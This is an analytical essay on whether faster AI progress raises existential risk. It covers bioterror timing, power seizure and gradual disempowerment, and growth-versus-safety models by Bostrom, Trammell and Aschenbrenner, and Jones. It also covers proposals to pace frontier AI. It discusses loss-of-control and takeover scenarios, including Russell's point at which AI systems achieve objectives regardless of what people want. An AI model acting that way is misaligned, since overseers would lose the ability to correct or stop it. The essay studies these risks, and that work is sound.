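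Defences must be widely adopted to work, even against an attack that only a few people use. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Many organisations had still not installed it 59 days later, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers around the world and disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts.

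## How speed could lead to existential catastrophe, 2014 to 2026

The English hospitals that WannaCry disrupted were working normally again within about a week, whereas an existential catastrophe is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the path from a failure to a permanent loss into four steps: the failure does real damage, the damage spreads widely, attempts to stop it fail, and the survivors are unable to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. If each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of permanent loss would be about 6%.

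Speed adds to existential risk only if it makes at least one of the steps toward catastrophe more likely. A widening gap between AI and the means of controlling it may not do so, because safeguards may start with a wide margin of safety.

### Attacks that arrive before defences

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang warn that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Faster research would help defenders too, so the danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration.

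Suppose terrorists need ten years of research to design a new virus. Defenders need six years of research to design a vaccine and three more to build factories and vaccinate people, so they finish a year before the virus is ready. If AI makes all research ten times faster, the virus takes one year and the vaccine 3.6, because building factories and vaccinating people still takes three. The world is unprotected for 2.6 years, even though research sped up equally on both sides. Governments could shorten that period by building the factories in advance.

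Such a virus would still be unlikely to kill everyone. If it killed 90% of people, about 830 million would survive, roughly the world's population in the second half of the eighteenth century. Anyone who calls this an existential risk also has to explain why the survivors would never rebuild.

### Seized power and lost control

Faster progress can turn a small lead into a large one. If a country is six months ahead of its rival, its AI systems are about 1.4 times as capable when ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. Ability on a test is not the same as military power, but a government or company with such a lead might be tempted to use it before courts and parliaments understood what it had.

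Past dictatorships ended when the dictator died, lost a war or lost the army's support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. AI police and soldiers might not refuse. Rulers could also build their own values into the systems that enforced their rule. The mechanism for permanence is clearer here than with the virus, but it depends on AI that can replace nearly everyone a regime needs.

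People could also lose control to the AI itself. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who distinguishes two transitions. In the later one, AI systems become able to achieve their objectives regardless of what people want. The earlier one comes when the time left before that point is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. For example, if dangerous systems are ten years away and a solution is eight years away, there is enough time. But if progress towards dangerous systems doubles in speed and safety research does not, only five years remain for eight years of work, and humanity has passed the earlier transition without any visible sign.

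Russell says most of the people he talks to think this has already happened, but that is informal opinion, and nobody knows either number. He also says that company staff are "not really even working on" control because they have to get the next version out. The competitive pressure he describes is real, but he overstates its effect, since OpenAI and Anthropic both publish research on monitoring their models.

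### Losing influence without a sudden jump

Kulveit's group describes a route that needs neither a leap in AI ability nor an AI system that plots against people. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour.

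If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer earn most of the income, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Oil states are a partial precedent, because rulers who can fund the state with oil money depend less on their citizens, who tend to have less say in government.

Voters could demand protection, but Kulveit and colleagues think many remedies would only shift the problem elsewhere. If the government paid everyone an income out of AI profits, people would rely on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Firms and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't.

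In the milder version, people live well but matter less and less. Someone whose income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold would have 2% of their former share of it. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Past oppressive systems relied on people, which limited how badly and for how long those systems could mistreat them. Kulveit's group fears that AI would remove this limit and could therefore make the loss permanent.

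In this account, the outcome depends less on speed than on how much institutions still need people. Fast progress gives regulators less time, but slow progress could also reduce that need below a critical level. If this account is right, a catastrophe could happen even if technological change doesn't accelerate.

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that in this account every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Kulveit's group does ask whether people would notice and stop the process, but answers "Not necessarily", which does not show that they would fail. Jedlička expects protest, political conflict and different choices in different countries. But he also thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause upheaval before it arrives, much as a rumour can cause a bank run.

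People might also keep most of their economic leverage until automation was nearly complete, as workers did in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues. They could then lose it quickly when machines took over the final tasks.

### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the usual scenarios "decisive" because a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe. She proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her main scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Unlike gradual disempowerment, it needs a triggering event and ends in ruin rather than in a prosperous world that people no longer run.

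Speed matters more in this version because societies need time to recover between shocks. A hypothetical society with 100 points of resilience that loses 10 in every crisis and regains 5 a year would hold steady with a crisis every two years. With one crisis a year, it would fall to 50 points in ten years, and with three a year it would reach zero in four. The frequency of crises would be what physicists call a control parameter, with a critical value of one every two years.

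Kasirzadeh leaves the measurement of real thresholds to other work, so nobody can tell how close one is. Recovery rates can also change, because people who have survived one crisis may be better prepared for the next. Many societies have collapsed, but others later rebuilt in the same places, so the scenario also needs a reason why this collapse would be final.

### When going faster is safer

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which grow the longer people remain in a dangerous state, from step risks, which are attached to a particular step. Someone crossing a minefield under fire has a reason to hurry because the chance of being shot is a state risk. The EA Forum's entry on state and step risks gives the example of asteroids, since the chance that one hits the Earth grows the longer people have no way to deflect them. Building the first superintelligent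 machine would carry a step risk.

Suppose the world currently faces a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and that superintelligence would end that risk. Waiting 100 years for superintelligence would then carry a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, risk of catastrophe, and waiting ten years a 1.0% risk. The table adds the risk from the transition to superintelligence itself.

| Path | Risk while waiting | Risk of the step | Total risk |
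|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years, careful step | 9.5% | 5% | 14.0% |
| 10 years, equally careful step | 1.0% | 5% | 5.9% |
| 10 years, hasty step | 1.0% | 13% | 13.9% |
| 10 years, reckless step | 1.0% | 20% | 20.8% |

Speed helps unless haste makes the step to AI much more dangerous, in this example by about eight percentage points. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought the risks of the pre-AI world were low compared with those of the step to AI, so he considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable.

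The argument for speed is also much stronger against a century of stagnation than against a short pause. Waiting one extra year adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, which a modest improvement in safety could easily offset.

### A model in which growth buys safety

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the case for speed into an economic model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a hazard rate, δ, the chance of catastrophe per year, which depends on the level of technology, A. If X is the sum of the hazard over all future time, the chance of surviving forever is

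S = e^(−X)

Each small advance in technology, dA, increases X by the hazard at that level multiplied by the time spent there, δ(A)·dA/(dA/dt). Passing through the same levels twice as fast halves the amount they add to X. Stopping forever at a level with any hazard makes X infinite. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is 37% after 1,000 years and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

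None of this shows that advanced technology will ever be safe. For that, they add a government that can give up some consumption for safety:

δ = c·A^α·x^β

Here c is a constant and x is the fraction of possible consumption that people enjoy. In the main example α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the entire gain on safety would consume as much as before at half the risk.

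Whether society makes such sacrifices depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. Rich people then gain little from more consumption and have much to lose, so they spend more and more on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and humanity has some chance of lasting indefinitely.

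If γ is 1.5 and the hazard today is 0.1%, the hazard peaks in about 25 years and the probability of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that probability by 0.7 percentage points, so even where speed improves survival in the model, the benefit of a decade's progress is small. The 0.1% is an assumption taken from a 2007 review of climate economics.

Risk may instead come from making advances, as with dangerous experiments. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. When progress becomes twice as fast and policy does not change, the effect depends on ζ. If ζ is 1, the yearly hazard doubles but lasts half as long, so total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples for half as long, so total risk doubles. Good policy can make faster progress safer in this case too,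 particularly if one precaution covers many experiments, as monitoring sewage for new viruses does. It helps less if every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". But they also allow that growth above some finite rate can increase risk, in a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

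Their theorem also assumes that everything relevant to risk speeds up together, or that governments respond well, so it doesn't cover the case in which institutions fall behind. The 2024 paper gives a counterexample that matches the bounded-adaptation premise. Safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, reducing the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while technology raises it in proportion to (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, total risk is finite. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The model therefore refutes the claim that slower growth is always safer, but it can't refute people who think institutions can't keep up, because under their assumption it also shows faster progress leading to catastrophe.

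*Summary: High risk, low reward* explains that Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model for making consumption the source of risk, when technology seems the more likely source. In the newer model, technology drives the hazard directly, and its creators believe it withstands the objection.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks when people should stop using AI if it brings both riches and a chance of extinction. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so they should continue. As people get richer, life becomes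 more valuable compared with extra consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

| γ | Years of AI use | Gain in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the cost is 12% and people should stop at once in all three cases. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and the answer depends heavily on them and on γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are hopeful about growth when γ is above 1, because people in their model can spend new wealth on safety. In Jones's simple model people can only switch the AI off, and a γ above 1 makes them cautious.

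Jones finds one large exception. If AI also helped people live much longer, the benefit and the loss would both be measured in years of life, so even people with a high γ might accept a large risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will die without some medical breakthrough. Someone who expected to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 400 more if they survived its arrival, and who cared only about their expected years of life, would accept any risk of immediate death below 90%. In many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends developing the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

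This is consistent with his earlier worry about the step, because here he counts only the interests of people alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and someone who gives those generations weight should accept only a much smaller risk. The version posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves the timing that would minimise existential risk for future work.

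### Did industry begin the final phase?

The economist Wim Naudé goes further than those who want AI to slow down, arguing in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026) that the industrial revolution began a terminal phase of human existence. He borrows a model from the astrophysicist Brandon Carter. If something requires k improbable steps within a limited period, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as t^k, so success usually comes late in the period. Naudé counts six such steps to industrialization, including a large population, suitable institutions and cheap energy, and concludes that humanity is near its end.

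Carter had an independent estimate of how long the Earth can support life. Naudé has no such estimate for humanity, because he is trying to find its remaining lifespan. His evidence for six steps is also weak. When he fitted the model to world output between AD 1 and 1700, he got a k of 0.6. He kept six and recalculated the output figures to match, so those figures aren't evidence for six steps.

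His estimates of the time left come from other arguments and differ enormously.

| Basis of the estimate | Time left |
|---|---|
| 117 billion births so far | even chance of an end within about 870 years |
| 326 years of industrial society so far | 95% chance of between 8 and 12,700 years |
| Waste heat, if energy use grows 2.3% a year | about 400 years |
| Waste heat, if AI makes the economy grow 35% a year | about 30 years |

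The births estimate is a version of the Doomsday Argument, which treats people alive today as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. If they are, there is an even chance that we are in the second half of all human births. Philosophers still dispute this reasoning. The estimate would also be the same without industry, so it is no evidence that industry is the cause.

The waste-heat calculation is more concrete. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and enough of it would boil the oceans. Naudé assumes that superintelligence makes energy use grow at 31.5% a year. His abstract gives 26 years until the oceans boil, but he mistakenly divided by 35%, and the correct figure is about 30. By then people would be producing almost twice as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, which is more energy than solar panels on the ground could supply. They would also have to keep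 increasing their energy use as the planet became unbearable. Like the 1960 population formula, the calculation doesn't allow for people changing their behaviour.

It does show how faster growth would shorten the time such a change takes. Waste heat would take about 200 years to rise from 1% of absorbed sunlight to 100% at 2.3% growth, but only about 15 years at Naudé's rate.

### Proposals to pace AI

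If AI is improving faster than people can make it safe, one remedy is to slow it down at the most dangerous points. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

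The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop. Suppose successive generations of AI would otherwise take four, three, two and one months. Adding a three-month wait to each makes them seven, six, five and four months. Progress still speeds up, but no generation can take less than three months, which by Ord's argument rules out a singularity.

A 90-day wait would add little state risk. At 0.1% a year, it adds about 0.025 percentage points, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of the next step by more than one in 4,000. The reduction must be larger if we count only people alive now, as Bostrom does. About 15 million people die every 90 days. If superintelligence would have saved them all, the wait would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost during it.

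*Axios* reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford assessments and evaluators that might bankrupt a small competitor, and its chief executive is proposing the rules. But the waiting period would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A rule can also reduce danger while serving a company's interests. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the risk depends partly on market structure, which affects how companies choose between speed and safety. Russell says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want to stop, but only if everyone else does, and only a government or a binding agreement could give them that assurance.

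Competition between countries is a harder objection. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead may be longer, but one 90-day wait that China didn't share could use up much of it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance. That might slow the race without a treaty, while also making an attack on a data centre, and retaliation for it, more likely.

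Countries and companies would also have to agree on what to limit. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes each one. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, *The Next Web* reported. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable.

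None of these proposals deals with gradual disempowerment, because a model could pass every safety test and still take over work that gives people influence. Slowing down would give people more time to respond, but companies and governments would still have the same reasons to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.
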